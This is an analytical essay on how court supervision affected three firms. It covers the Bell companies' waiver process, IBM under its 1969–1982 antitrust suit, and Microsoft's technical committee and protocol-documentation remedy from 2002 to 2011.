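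A hypothetical example shows why a high approval rate counts against a slow review process. Suppose the companies file 100 requests, each worth $10 million a year to customers, and reviewers approve 90 after a year's wait. The wait costs customers $900 million, so even if all ten refusals are correct, each must prevent more than $90 million of harm on average for the review to be worthwhile. If the reviewers had refused half the requests, that threshold would be only $10 million. Approval after a long wait therefore suggests delay, unless the review had benefits beyond the harm prevented by refusals.

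Court review may have prevented harm through the conditions attached to approvals. If the conditions on the 90 approved projects prevented $10 million of harm each, that alone would cover the cost of the wait. Approval rates also leave out plans that the companies never filed because they expected to lose. The two withdrawals in 1984 fit this explanation, but the companies were not generally timid. In the 1987 review, the motions before Greene together sought the removal of all the business bans, so it is hard to identify any doubtful requests that the companies held back.

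Fear of the process could also discourage harmless plans. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, one Bell company sought a court ruling before testing an information service in five Pennsylvania areas. There are no good counts of projects abandoned under the decree, but *Telecommunications Regulation and New Services*, a study of state regulation in Indiana, suggests how large the effect could be. When the state moved to lighter rules, approval delays almost disappeared and the telephone company created new services at three times the old rate. The study's model predicts that customers would have received 12 times as many services if the lighter rules had applied throughout. State price regulation differs from an antitrust waiver, so the ratio may not carry over, but measuring only the delays on filed requests would miss services that were never developed.

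### What voice mail and mobile phones cost in lost years

*Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, by the MIT economist Hausman (1997), is the best-known attempt to estimate the cost of waiting for permission. In 1981 AT&T asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to let it offer voice mail as part of local telephone service, and the FCC refused. The decree then barred the Bell companies from information services, including voice mail. The FCC reversed itself in 1986, Judge Greene relaxed his ban in March 1988, and the companies introduced the service in 1990. Hausman estimates that the FCC and the court together delayed it by five to seven years.

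He valued each lost year as the difference between what customers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay. He used prices and sales in 18 states from 1991 to 1994 to estimate how demand fell as the price rose. In his most conservative calculation, the average price is $8 a month and the last customer gives up the service at about $13. If demand falls in a straight line, the average customer gains half of the $5 difference each month, and 16 million customers gain $480 million a year. His preferred estimate is $1.27 billion and his highest is $2.1 billion. Ariel Pakes, an economist who commented on the paper, doubted the statistical model but found the lower bound convincing.

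The decree accounts for only part of the delay in voice mail. Until 1986 the FCC would have kept the Bell companies from offering voice mail anyway, and the FCC began approving their detailed plans only in 1988, the year Greene relaxed the ban. The decree alone therefore held up the service for about two years at most. If each year of delay cost customers between $480 million and $1.27 billion, two years would have cost them roughly $1 billion to $2.5 billion, and probably less, since demand would have been lower in the 1980s.

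Hausman's much larger figure, close to $100 billion for mobile telephones, comes from the years the FCC spent deciding who should receive the radio frequencies, not from the waiver process. Commercial service began in 1983, before the break-up took effect. The delay may also have had a benefit. Gregory Rosston, then the FCC's deputy chief economist, noted in a published reply that the rules proposed in the mid-1970s would have given the frequencies to a single operator in each area, whereas customers in 1983 got two.

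The paper names no sponsor, but Hausman discloses that he testified for local telephone companies in the FCC's 1996 dispute over the prices they could charge competitors, and the paper attacks the FCC's side of that dispute. Rosston worked for the FCC. The mobile telephone estimate rests partly on a confidential survey of operators, which outsiders cannot check. The FCC worried that companies would use revenue from regulated services to subsidize new ones, and the paper estimates the harm from this at less than $100,000. It leaves out other dangers that Pakes raised, such as a company that starts early, becomes dominant and charges more later.

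### Innovation after the break-up

Greene was sure that the decree had worked. In 1995 he wrote that long-distance prices had fallen by about half in eleven years, after inflation, and that the period had seen an "unprecedented flowering of innovation". One of his examples was voice mail, which the decree had kept the Bell companies from selling. He had supervised the decree throughout, so he was hardly neutral about it. Long-distance prices also fell because the FCC moved some of the cost of local lines from long-distance calls to customers' monthly bills.

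In *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (2022), the economists Markus Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer used patents to test the claim about innovation. They found that patenting by American inventors in telecommunications rose by nearly a fifth after the break-up and became more diverse, and that companies unrelated to the Bell System produced the increase. The bottleneck theory predicts this result. After 1984 the local companies no longer had a parent whose factories they were expected to favour, so outsiders gained the customers they had lacked when Bell's patents became free in 1956.

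The finding supports the break-up, but it is weaker evidence about the waiver process. Separate ownership, rules on equal treatment of long-distance carriers and the business bans all began together in 1984, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects. The bans may have reassured inventors that the Bell companies would not favour their own equipment, but they may just as well have kept seven well-funded firms from inventing more. Separate ownership had the advantage of working without anyone's approval, while each waiver required officials who heard mostly from interested parties to make a new judgment about the future.

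### The Telecommunications Act of 1996

Congress had already tried to take decisions about the bans away from Greene. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Antitrust Reform Act of 1992* (1992) would have sent the Bell companies' applications to the attorney general, who would have had to publish them within ten days. The 1996 Act replaced the decree's restrictions with its own rules and gave the decision to the FCC. To sell long distance to its local customers, a Bell company now had to satisfy a 14-point checklist showing that it had opened its local network to competitors. The FCC had to consult the Justice Department and rule within 90 days.

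Rosston described long distance as a "carrot" for opening local markets, and suggested that the FCC might have held back voice mail in the 1980s for the same reason. Hausman answered that customers are the "ultimate pawns" in such bargains. The 1996 Act did at least make the terms public. Under the decree, a Bell company had to show that there was no substantial possibility that it could use its monopoly power to impede competition. The Act instead gave it a list of requirements, most of which it could meet by its own actions. The FCC rejected the first several applications, and Bell Atlantic won the first approval, for New York, in December 1999.

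## IBM under threat of break-up, 1969 to 1982

On 25 January 1956, the day after AT&T accepted its first decree, IBM settled an antitrust case. The government had sued in 1952 over tabulating machines, which sorted and counted data punched into cards. It put IBM's share of that market at 90 percent. IBM leased its machines and would not sell them. The decree required IBM to offer them for sale on terms comparable to its leases, and to license its present and future patents at reasonable rates. According to Langlois, IBM also had to sell competitors enough card presses to bring its own share of the punched card market below half within seven years.

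Thomas Watson Jr., who became chief executive that year, thought he had won, because he expected electronic computers to replace tabulating machines and the decree left IBM free to build them. AT&T's decree kept AT&T out of the computer business. Picker (2019), in *The Arc of Monopoly*, argues that this may have removed the most technically sophisticated competitor from a new market. By 1967, according to press reports, IBM had about 70 percent of the computer market and Honeywell, the next largest company, had 7.4 percent.

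The Justice Department opened an investigation that January and sued on 17 January 1969, the last working day of the Johnson administration. It wanted a court to split IBM into several companies. It alleged, among other things, that IBM had

- tied its software to its hardware by charging one price for both;
- given software away to protect its share of the hardware market;
- built "fighting machines", designed to intimidate a particular rival and not to make a profit;
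- announced products that it had little prospect of delivering on time.

The trial began in 1975 and lasted six years. One government witness testified for more than six months. On 8 January 1982 William Baxter, the official who settled the government's second case against AT&T, dropped the IBM suit as "without merit". IBM had spent 13 years under threat of a break-up, but no judge had ordered it to change anything. The 1956 decree was still in force, but it dealt with leasing, patents and cards. IBM could launch new products without outside approval, unlike the Bell companies, which needed Judge Greene's approval for new businesses. IBM's case therefore helps show how the threat of a break-up can affect a firm without court supervision.

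Wu (2020), in *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow*, argues that the antitrust suit against IBM had large effects. His title refers to the idea that a firm behaves better while an enforcer stands beside it, even if the enforcer never makes an arrest. He credits the suit with hastening the rise of an independent software industry and leaving room for competitors in personal computers. Langlois replies that competition and IBM's own structure explain almost all of this. They disagree about three decisions but agree that the suit changed life inside the company.

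### Lawyers in the meetings

Watson wrote in his memoir that the case "began to color everything we did". Managers had to give up military metaphors and call a high market share "market leadership". The reporter Paul Carroll, whom Wu quotes, described lawyers deciding what people could say in meetings. Employees could not discuss IBM's market share, or had to define the market so broadly that the figure meant nothing. One such market included word processors, supercomputers, paper and pencils. Executives could not analyse competitors, and developers could not buy a rival's machine to see what was in it.

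The economist Don Waldman likewise found that lawyers gained control over even the most technical parts of the business. They had a reason to attend product meetings, because anything IBM launched could become part of the case. Stapp (2020), in *The Ghosts of Antitrust Past*, notes that products developed after 1969 accounted for over half of the alleged violations when the trial opened.

One way to sort these rules is by whether they could have prevented any of the conduct the government alleged. The ban on military metaphors could not have, because a manager can plan to drive out a rival in polite language. It only spared IBM's lawyers from explaining the metaphors in court. The rule about market share was similar. The government needed to show that IBM had monopoly power, so a memo boasting of a large share was useful evidence, but removing the number did not change IBM's share.

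The ban on studying competitors is harder to judge. Engineers need to know what a rival sells to design a machine aimed at it, so the ban may have made predatory designs less likely. But engineers also study rival machines to build better ones, which is legal and good for customers. IBM gave up a mostly harmless activity for an uncertain reduction in a harmful one, so the ban looks more like chill than caution.

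The lack of a court order probably encouraged rules of this kind. A defendant awaiting trial has no list of forbidden acts to check its conduct against, as it would under a decree, but its lawyers know which documents the other side would like to find. The bluntest example came from a 1968 lawsuit against IBM by Control Data, a maker of very fast computers. Control Data compiled a large database of alleged predatory acts by IBM and its salespeople, which the Justice Department hoped to use. When Control Data settled in 1973, it agreed to hand over the database, and IBM immediately destroyed it.

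IBM may also have competed less because of the suit, as the legal scholar William Kovacic thought. The law professor Richard Epstein, whom Stapp quotes, argued more specifically that IBM raised prices to lose market share and so strengthen its legal defence. In Epstein's figures, its share fell from about 50 percent in 1969 to 37 percent in 1982, and it cut prices only after the suit ended. (The government's estimate was about 70 percent, so the two were evidently measuring different markets.) If Epstein is right, the suit made customers pay more, which is the harm that antitrust law exists to prevent. However, the figures do not establish that IBM wanted to shrink, because it was also losing sales to other companies' smaller computers.

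### Rules that matched the allegations

A few of IBM's new rules did address conduct alleged in the complaint. Martin Goetz argued the software companies' side for years as an executive of Applied Data Research, which sued IBM in April 1969. He recalled at the Computer History Museum's *ADAPSO Reunion Workshop* (2002) that after the Control Data suit IBM would not announce hardware until it had a prototype. That rule addressed the charge that IBM froze the market by announcing machines it could not deliver. IBM's lawyers also required every program it sold to make a profit, which limited its ability to use cheap software to sell hardware.

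The workshop brought together former members of ADAPSO, a trade association for software and computing services companies that met regularly with IBM from the 1970s. Burton Grad, who had been one of IBM's representatives at these meetings, said that they were part of the reason IBM revised its guidelines on business conduct. He also remembered a rule that IBM's own programmers could not have technical information about IBM systems before the company published it. The others did not confirm the rule. Lee Keet, a competitor, remembered only that IBM had considered one, and Goetz doubted that IBM ever explicitly changed its practices.

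Keet's own experience counts against the idea that the suit restrained IBM. He sold Task/Master, a program that let many terminals share one mainframe. By his account, it had more than 20 percent of the market in 1978, when IBM tied its competing program, CICS, to one of its database systems. When Keet complained, IBM's representatives agreed that it was a tie-in, told him he could sue, and offered him contract programming work as compensation. He did neither. The government's trial, in which tying was a central issue, was then in its third year.

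In the early 1980s IBM combined 14 programs, including an operating system, in a package for smaller computers. It later let customers leave out a program and pay less. Keet, who had once sold computers for IBM, thought the company was fairly ethical at its core but its salespeople would use any tool they had. Grad agreed that a salesman who broke the rules had little to fear unless someone caught him publicly.

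Oscar Schachter, who had chaired ADAPSO's committee on IBM, believed that the association had slowed IBM down but prevented little. These are competitors' memories, some of them 30 years old, and Schachter was judging the effect of the association's pressure, not of the lawsuit. But Grad had worked for IBM, and he described the same gap between the rules at headquarters and the behaviour of the sales force.

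### Why IBM began charging for software

In the 1960s IBM charged customers a single price for a computer, its programs, training and the help of "systems engineers", who worked with customers to design and write their applications. Other manufacturers did the same. IBM's decision to price these things separately, which the industry calls unbundling, is the best documented of the three disputed decisions.

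In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Burton Grad (IBM)* (2007), Grad, who worked on IBM's change to selling software, said that his manager, Archie McGill, had proposed it in 1967 and again in 1968, and that senior management refused both times. Giving programs away did not reduce IBM's hardware sales, and nobody had yet shown that software could make much money.

Burke Marshall, IBM's general counsel, considered the single price a glaring violation of antitrust law and expected IBM to lose if it had to defend it. Competitors could sue over the tie between products, and customers could sue because some received much more help than others for the same money. The lawyers hoped IBM might avoid a government suit by acting first. On 6 December 1968 the company announced that it would change its pricing, and Watson set up a task force of more than 100 people to work out how.

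IBM made the announcement six weeks before the government sued, so the later litigation cannot have caused it. IBM was responding to the investigation, to Control Data and to the suit it expected. The reform did not bring the benefit IBM had hoped for. Grad thought it even helped the government, because IBM now appeared to admit that its old practice was wrong.

On 23 June 1969 IBM put separate prices on 17 programs and most of its services, and cut hardware prices by 3 percent. A customer that had been paying $1 million a year for equipment saved $30,000, which had to cover the programs and services no longer included. Critics complained that the cut was too small to leave customers much to spend on independent software. Operating systems remained free because the hardware divisions insisted on it. Grad later conceded that IBM had no underlying theory for deciding which software to charge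 for.

Langlois thinks the antitrust threat only sped up a change that was already coming. In 1964 IBM had introduced System/360, a family of computers that could run the same programs. Hardware was becoming cheaper to make, but programming still took a lot of labour, so software took up a growing part of IBM's budget. Competitors had also begun to sell equipment compatible with System/360. Their customers could use IBM's software, and IBM had no way to charge them for it.

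Watts Humphrey, who ran IBM's programming, supports parts of both accounts. He wrote that the 1956 decree was the "initial trigger", but that management eventually acted "for competitive reasons as well as to prevent an antitrust suit". In InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 10*, he recalled that IBM's lawyers were very worried about bundling when a corporate committee began to study software prices. He also told the interviewer that everybody had expected IBM to charge for programs sooner or later.

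IBM's free operating systems help to decide between these accounts. IBM kept giving them away after 1969, even though makers of compatible computers had the most to gain from them, and began charging in the late 1970s. By then, Goetz recalled, Amdahl and Japanese manufacturers were selling whole computers that ran IBM's operating systems. So commercial pressure led IBM to unbundle these programs, as Langlois would predict, but almost a decade later than the others. For the programs that IBM priced in 1969, the legal threat probably brought unbundling forward by several years.

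Hugh Williams worked with Grad on the software part of the task force. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Hugh Williams and Burton Grad* (1985), he said that IBM would have put off unbundling for another five years if it could, and that it had had "no positive motivation". IBM's forecasts fit this account. Its marketing staff would support a prediction of only 40 sales for CICS, and IBM eventually sold about 15,000. Franklin Fisher, an economist who testified for IBM, later denied that antitrust had caused the change and attributed it mainly to the cost of supporting customers. Watson, who made the decision, contradicts him in his memoir.

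### What unbundling opened up

Independent companies did well in some of the markets where IBM stopped giving away its products and services. Several built successful database programs in competition with IBM's IMS. Customers also balked at IBM's fees for systems engineers, and much of that work went to outside firms. Little changed elsewhere. IBM's CICS kept most of its market, and no major firm challenged its mainframe operating systems even after IBM began charging for them.

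Wu compares the cost of the case with a software industry now worth more than a trillion dollars a year in the United States. That comparison exaggerates what the legal threat achieved. In 1987, 18 years after the change, American sales of packaged software were still only $5.9 billion, compared with $14.2 billion for custom programming services. Packaged software became a major industry with the personal computer. The defensible claim is only that legal pressure ended one of the practices in the government's complaint perhaps five years early and gave independent firms a start. Even so, the change is the clearest example of caution in IBM's story, since customers could now buy a program from someone else without also paying IBM for its version.

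### The IBM PC

When IBM introduced its personal computer in 1981, it used a processor from Intel and an operating system from Microsoft, then a small company. This was a sharp break from IBM's usual practice of making everything itself. IBM's agreement also let Microsoft sell the operating system to other manufacturers, who soon used it in copies of IBM's machine. By 1986 more than half of the IBM-compatible computers sold carried other companies' names.

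Wu sees the lawsuit's influence in the open design, although he accepts that speed was the main reason for it. Frank Cary, then chief executive, wanted a product within a year. In InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 13*, Humphrey said that the existing divisions ignored Cary's request, so Cary set up a separate group that reported to him. The group needed about 20 programmers, but IBM's programmers belonged to the hardware divisions, which would not spare any. It had to get its software elsewhere, and Cary allowed this without insisting that IBM own the software. Humphrey and a few colleagues thought IBM was giving away its crown jewels. Humphrey did not mention antitrust as a reason for any of these decisions.

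IBM went to Microsoft to save time, but that doesn't explain why it accepted a non-exclusive licence, since an exclusive one would have taken no longer. Wu relies on Joseph Porac, who studied the deal and concluded that IBM had two main motives. It had had bad experiences developing operating systems, and its "antitrust phobia" made it reluctant to control small companies too tightly. Charles Ferguson and Charles Morris similarly wrote that IBM feared lawsuits from software companies if it owned the operating system.

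That fear is hard to reconcile with IBM's offer, also described in Wu's chapter, to buy a competing operating system, CP/M, outright. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, gave a simpler explanation in a 1994 interview quoted by Stapp, saying that Microsoft insisted on the right to sell to other manufacturers and in return charged IBM a low fixed fee with no royalty. Gates had good reason to credit his own cleverness, but the bargain also made sense for IBM. In 1980 few people imagined that personal computers would threaten the mainframe, so exclusivity seemed to be worth little.

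IBM did not intend to open the PC market to competitors. It kept control of the BIOS, the built-in code that connects the operating system to the hardware, and expected copyright law to stop anyone from copying it. Compaq and others got around this by having engineers who had never seen IBM's code write their own version. Since IBM relied on copyright to keep competitors out, it was probably not inviting them in to please the Justice Department. Antitrust may have made IBM's negotiators less demanding, but there is stronger evidence that speed, price and a misjudgment of the market explain its choices.

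### Suppliers that IBM did not buy

Wu's third example dates from 1986, after the case had ended, when Gates offered IBM the chance to buy 10 percent of Microsoft and IBM declined. William Lowe, the first head of the PC project, told Carroll that IBM did not want people to think it dominated the personal computer market too thoroughly. Lowe was close to the business, so his explanation is better evidence than guesses about the 1980 licence. It also suggests that a threat can influence a firm for years after a prosecutor withdraws it.

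But IBM was not afraid of every such investment. Langlois points out that in late 1982, less than a year after the suit ended, IBM paid $250 million for 12 percent of Intel to keep the chipmaker in business. Perhaps a stake in Microsoft seemed more dangerous because IBM's competitors depended on Microsoft's software. Even so, it is unclear whether refusing the stake prevented any harm. Ten percent would not have given IBM control of Microsoft, and nobody knows whether IBM would have used a larger holding to shut out its competitors.

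In a 2012 study on which Langlois draws, Timothy Bresnahan, Shane Greenstein and Rebecca Henderson explained IBM's decline in personal computers differently. A firm running an old business and a new one has to share some things between them, such as its name and sales force. When the two need opposite policies, the managers of the older, richer business tend to get their way. At IBM the mainframe divisions wanted the PC to fit into the company's wider plans. The PC unit lost its direct line to top management in 1983 and the last of its independence in 1985.

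In 1987 IBM launched the PS/2, a new line of personal computers with a proprietary internal connection designed partly to work with its larger computers. The machines did not run all the older software, and buyers stayed away. Fear of antitrust cannot explain the failure, because the government suit had ended five years earlier and IBM was openly trying to take control of the market it had started. IBM failed because customers could buy compatible machines from other companies.

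The suit may, however, have helped the PC, an effect neither side stresses. Cary had divided IBM's smaller businesses into independent units partly to encourage innovation and partly, according to Wu, because he thought a court might break up the company. The PC came from one of these units, and IBM began to absorb the unit a year after the threat disappeared. The timing suggests that the threat had helped keep the unit independent, but pressure from the mainframe divisions would explain it equally well.

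### Four years and 300 people

Lowe later explained that he had bought parts from outside because anything IBM did in the usual way took four years and 300 people. The lawyers Carroll and Waldman wrote about may be partly to blame. Checking documents and attending technical meetings must have taken up some time, and bans on ordinary research into competitors probably led to worse decisions as well.

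Most of the slowness seems to have had other causes. Before the suit, IBM had spent about $30 million on TSS, an operating system that let many people use one computer at once, and then cancelled it. Humphrey recalled that TSS ran six or seven months late because IBM kept adding functions, and that the company's main software was improving in the meantime. When Cary asked for a personal computer, he met resistance from divisions that controlled their own staff and saw no benefit in helping.

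The PC is the best evidence that the lawsuit was not the main thing slowing IBM. Lowe's group, working outside the company's normal procedures, finished it in about a year, while the government was still suing for a break-up. If the lawsuit had been the main obstacle, IBM should also have become quicker after the case ended in January 1982, but it put the PC unit back under those procedures. The lawsuit may still have contributed, since habits formed because of it could have lasted after it ended. A better test would compare how long IBM took to develop similar products before, during and after the suit, but Wu and Langlois rely on individual episodes.

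The legal threat made IBM act faster on software. Senior managers had rejected two proposals to charge for programs, but after the lawyers' warning the company went from an announcement to a price list in just over six months. The lawyers had identified a specific practice that IBM could change, and Watson believed that keeping it would cost more than giving it up. The rules about vocabulary and market share lasted much longer and gave managers no similar decision to make.

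## Microsoft's technical committee, 2002 to 2011

Microsoft was under a break-up order for only about a year, until an appeals court threw it out in June 2001. From November 2002 to May 2011 it operated under a detailed set of rules, and outside experts with an office on its campus could read its source code. Microsoft's lawyers could consult the rules to see what might count against the company, whereas IBM's lawyers had had to guess.

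The illegal conduct concerned "middleware", software that runs on top of an operating system and can run other programs. In the 1990s the main examples were Netscape's web browser and Sun's Java. If enough developers had written programs for these instead of for Windows, the programs would have run on any operating system, and customers would have had less reason to stay with Windows. The appeals court found that Microsoft had restricted what computer makers could install, made internet providers and software companies favour its browser, misled Java developers and threatened Intel over a Java project. The court sent the case to a new judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, to write a remedy that fitted those findings.

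### What Microsoft could no longer do

Two nearly identical judgments bound Microsoft. The Justice Department and nine states settled with the company. Nine other states and the District of Columbia sought tougher terms, but after 32 days of hearings Judge Kollar-Kotelly gave them much the same ones. Under the Justice Department's *Third Revised Proposed Final Judgment*, Microsoft could not punish a computer maker for promoting rival software or for selling a machine that also ran another operating system. It had to license Windows to the 20 largest makers on uniform terms and let all of them see the royalties. Makers could put icons for rival programs on the desktop, and users could choose those programs as defaults. Microsoft could not reward companies for promoting its software exclusively.

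Some of the rules governed the design of Windows. If a computer maker had arranged the icons on a new machine to favour a rival's browser, Windows could not rearrange them without asking the user, and it could not ask until 14 days after the machine first started. Microsoft also had to publish the interfaces through which its own middleware obtained services from Windows, so that a rival's middleware could use them too.

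The judgments had a term of five years, half the Justice Department's usual one. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2008), Kollar-Kotelly recalled choosing the shorter term because the industry changed too fast for anyone in 2002 to write a remedy that would suit it in 2012. She had also found little dispute that Microsoft had long since stopped many of the acts for which the courts had held it liable. That finding supports what the company told her in 2002, and it limits how much of Microsoft's later good conduct can be attributed to the bans.

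### Experts on the campus

The settlement created a technical committee of three experts in software design and programming. The plaintiffs chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Nobody who had worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the past year could serve, and members could not do such work for two years after serving. They had a permanent office at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, Washington, and could interview staff, copy documents, use any system that employees used and study the source code.

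Microsoft paid for the committee's work but had little control over the cost. The plaintiffs approved the fees, and if Microsoft contested an expense in court, it had to prove the expense was unreasonable and would usually owe the committee's legal costs even if it won. The members worked for the plaintiffs and reported to them every six months, and immediately if they suspected a breach. They could not speak publicly about their work or testify, and the plaintiffs could not use their findings as evidence against Microsoft. These rules gave engineers less reason to hide a problem from the committee, but the public learned of its work only from what the parties told the judge.

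Microsoft also had an internal compliance officer who gave every officer and director a copy of the judgment, arranged a yearly briefing and collected their signed promises to obey it. Signed promises like these easily become symbolic compliance.

The states that refused to settle were "unwaveringly critical" of the technical committee, so Kollar-Kotelly left it out of their judgment. Instead, at least three outside members of Microsoft's board formed a compliance committee and hired the compliance officer. By July 2004 these states had retained their own technical expert, Craig Hunt, who worked alongside the technical committee they had opposed. Their lawyers later acknowledged in court that the technical committee was valuable. Because these states had argued against it at length, their change of mind is better evidence of its value than praise from the Justice Department, which had negotiated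 its creation.

### Changes before release

In the summer of 2004 the plaintiffs began to examine Windows Vista, the successor to Windows XP, with the committee's help. Vista did not reach the public until January 2007, so they could raise objections while Microsoft could still easily act on them. Microsoft changed the product before release, particularly the way it set default programs. The committee also wrote tools that let makers of rival middleware test whether their products would work on Vista. The plaintiffs examined the search feature in Internet Explorer 7, Microsoft's browser, months before consumers received a test version.

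Concerns arose under almost every ban. In 2003 the plaintiffs questioned how Windows launched Internet Explorer automatically. In 2005 they objected to a draft specification for a promotional CD because it contained an exclusivity requirement, similar to those the appeals court had condemned in Microsoft's browser deals. Three years of briefings and signatures had evidently not stopped Microsoft from drafting such terms. In each case the parties negotiated a solution, and nobody asked the judge to rule.

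This was caution, because Microsoft changed products and contracts it would otherwise have shipped or signed. But nobody has measured how much harm the changes prevented, and by 2007 rivals had other ways to reach customers, including programs that ran in a web browser on any computer. Early access made the review less disruptive than the Bell companies' waivers, because Microsoft did not need permission to release Vista and a slow reviewer could not delay it just by failing to answer.

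### Five thousand pages that did not work

Most of the effort under the judgments went into Section III.E, which covered communications protocols, the rules by which computers exchange messages. Two computers must follow the same protocol to communicate. Microsoft had its own protocols for connecting Windows computers to its servers, the central machines that serve many users, and had never formally documented them, even for its own staff. It now had to license them to outsiders on reasonable terms. The government reasoned that programs were moving from desktop computers to servers, and that middleware on a rival's server might one day threaten Windows as Netscape once had. Rival servers would first have to work with Windows computers as well as Microsoft's own servers did.

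In August 2002 Microsoft offered the licences with about 5,000 pages of documentation, which some ten technical writers had produced over nine months. By July 2003 four companies had signed. The plaintiffs first focused on the price and terms, which Microsoft eased repeatedly. In January 2004 the plaintiffs told the judge about a complaint that the documents were incomplete, and by April the committee's investigation had convinced them that the documents needed "substantial revision".

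The committee tested Microsoft's documents by having its engineers write a working prototype of each protocol from Microsoft's description of it. William Page, a law professor, and Seldon Childers, a lawyer and former software developer, describe this method in *Measuring Compliance with Compulsory Licensing Remedies in the American Microsoft Case* (2009). Whenever a description was wrong or incomplete, the engineers logged a "technical documentation issue", gave it a priority and sent it to Microsoft to fix. The prototypes showed that a competent engineer could not rely on the documents. An inspector with a checklist would have missed this, because Microsoft had delivered the 5,000 pages on schedule.

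Microsoft's first repair plans failed. In January 2005 the parties expected to finish within a year, but by October Microsoft was forecasting a delay of at least ten more months. It admitted it had underestimated how big and expensive the job would be. Early in 2006 Microsoft offered licensees the Windows source code, and the committee began using the code to resolve issues itself, but the backlog still grew.

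In May 2006 Robert Muglia, a senior vice-president, concluded that correcting flaws one at a time would not work. Microsoft rewrote the documentation from scratch for engineers who knew little about Windows. The parties called this the "reset", and they agreed to extend the protocol clause from November 2007 to November 2009. Microsoft also promised not to oppose the plaintiffs if they later asked for three more years. The new documentation grew to more than 25,000 pages. In February 2007 Microsoft reported that it had overlooked some protocols in its own code. One consulting firm then checked Microsoft's search, and another looked for protocols it might still have missed.

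| | People working on the documents | Licensees |
|---|---|---|
| July 2003 | 10 | 4 |
| March 2006 | 83 | |
| May 2006 | 210 | |
| August 2007 | | 41, of which 13 were shipping products |
| January–February 2008 | 630 | 47, of which 16 were producing products |
| June 2008 | 750 | |

The later staff figures overstate how many people this clause required, because they include people who prepared similar documents for the European Commission, which had its own case against Microsoft. Even so, in early 2008 Microsoft had about 13 people working on the documents for every licensee, and nearly 40 for every licensee that was making a product.

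### Cooperative, but never in compliance

In October 2007, with the other bans about to expire, two groups of states asked Kollar-Kotelly to extend nearly all of the decree to November 2012. The Justice Department opposed the request in its *Brief of the United States as Amicus Curiae* (2007). On 29 January 2008 she extended the other bans as well, but only to November 2009.

Her opinion described Microsoft's conduct in negotiations as "overwhelmingly cooperative" and, in many respects, a model for companies in long and complex cases. It also found that "practically speaking, Microsoft has never complied with Section III.E", because the documents did not work. Each time a plan failed, Microsoft agreed to a new one, so the plaintiffs never asked for a finding of breach, and she saw no benefit in making one on her own initiative. Everyone had expected usable documents by February 2003 at the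 latest. Five years later, more than 900 issues from the committee's tests of the rewritten set were still open.

Kollar-Kotelly blamed Microsoft for the delay. The documents were new and complex, but nothing in the technology or the market had changed since 2002 to make them easier to write. Microsoft could have produced them at the outset if it had assigned enough people, but it had started with ten. It had also not reported the problems to her. The plaintiffs had found most of them through the committee, and Microsoft had proposed the reset only under pressure from the plaintiffs and from her.

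The judge extended the other bans because a company might need them to benefit from the protocols. Suppose a licensee used the protocols to build a server that sent out video, and then wanted to offer its own player for Windows computers. The ban on retaliation would protect a computer maker that installed the player, and the rule on defaults would let users choose it. If those provisions lapsed before the protocol documents were ready, the licensee could build the server but would lose its protection on the desktop. She found that the unforeseen delay met the *Rufo* test for modifying a decree. She stressed in the *Executive Summary* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2008), written for the public, that the extension was not a punishment and that her oversight had to end at some point.

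The ruling also shows a weakness of supervision by negotiation. Cooperation kept the dispute out of court and let the committee influence the work directly. But it meant that Microsoft never faced a penalty for missing a deadline, which may be one reason the company took nearly four years to assign enough staff. In 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the documents needed at least 18 more months of supervision, and Microsoft agreed. The judgments expired in May 2011.

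### Did the test demand too much?

Page and Childers accept that the documents had to be complete, accurate and usable, but they object to how the judge measured this. She required "certifiably complete, accurate, and useable" documentation, and in practice the committee did the certifying. It counted every flaw its own prototypes revealed, whether or not a real developer would ever encounter it. Page and Childers conclude that the standard required something close to perfection.

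A software company has a release date and fixes the faults that matter most before then. The plaintiffs had no such deadline, and they had little reason to declare the work finished, since Microsoft paid for all the testing and some of the states wanted supervision to last until 2012. By June 2008 licensees' work with the documents had revealed 1,276 issues, and Microsoft had resolved all but 12. Microsoft had told the court in an earlier report that it knew of no case in which flaws in the documents had stopped a licensee from using a protocol, and the plaintiffs had not contradicted it. In 2007 the European Commission had accepted Microsoft's documents in its own case because they were good enough "that a software development project can be based on" them, subject to continuing corrections.

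Their deeper objection is that the clause was not based on any violation, since nobody had proved, or even formally alleged, at trial that Microsoft used its protocols to shut out rivals. That complaint came up during talks about the remedy. Nor had anyone shown that many companies wanted the protocols. The appeals court upheld the clause in 2004 while acknowledging how hard it is to regulate conduct that has not broken the law. Page and Childers had already concluded in an earlier article, *Software Development as an Antitrust Remedy* (2007), that the clause had not opened the desktop operating system market to more competition.

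Kollar-Kotelly responded to the low demand by calling the clause "aspirational", meant to give rivals an opportunity and not to guarantee that they used it. She also said better documents might attract more licensees, and she found compelling the states' argument that companies would hesitate to sign until an outsider had confirmed that the documents worked. Page and Childers reply that, if so, the number of licensees should have risen quickly after 2006, as the documents improved, the royalty fell to zero and Microsoft offered free technical help. Instead, it grew by fewer than ten a year. Most developers did not need the protocols because they could use public internet standards or add their own software to the Windows computer.

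The licensees' low count of unresolved problems is weaker evidence than it looks, because it leaves out companies that never became licensees after the poor early documents put them off. Microsoft's own staff also decided which of a licensee's questions counted as flaws. The early failure was real, since Microsoft threw out much of its own work in 2006.

But Page and Childers are probably right about the later years. After the reset, each further correction cost Microsoft a great deal and helped few developers. The one licensee they considered really important was Samba, which writes Windows-compatible server software, and it signed after the European case. That case was about competition in servers, where good documents clearly mattered. The American clause came from a theory about the future of desktop computers, and web programs and Apple had become a bigger threat to Windows than anything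 the protocols made possible.

The committee was very good at establishing whether Microsoft had done what it promised, but it had no authority to decide whether the promise was still worth the effort. That decision was up to the plaintiffs and the judge, who had far less direct contact with the developers.

### Engineers, lawyers and mobile phones

Steven Sinofsky worked on Microsoft Office when the verdict came and moved to Windows in early 2006, where complying with the settlement became part of his job. In "063. Managing the Antitrust Verdict," a chapter of his memoir *Hardcore Software*, he writes that the real challenge was cultural. He wanted his engineers to do what was best for customers and stop "pre-judging every action through a legal process" in which they had little expertise.

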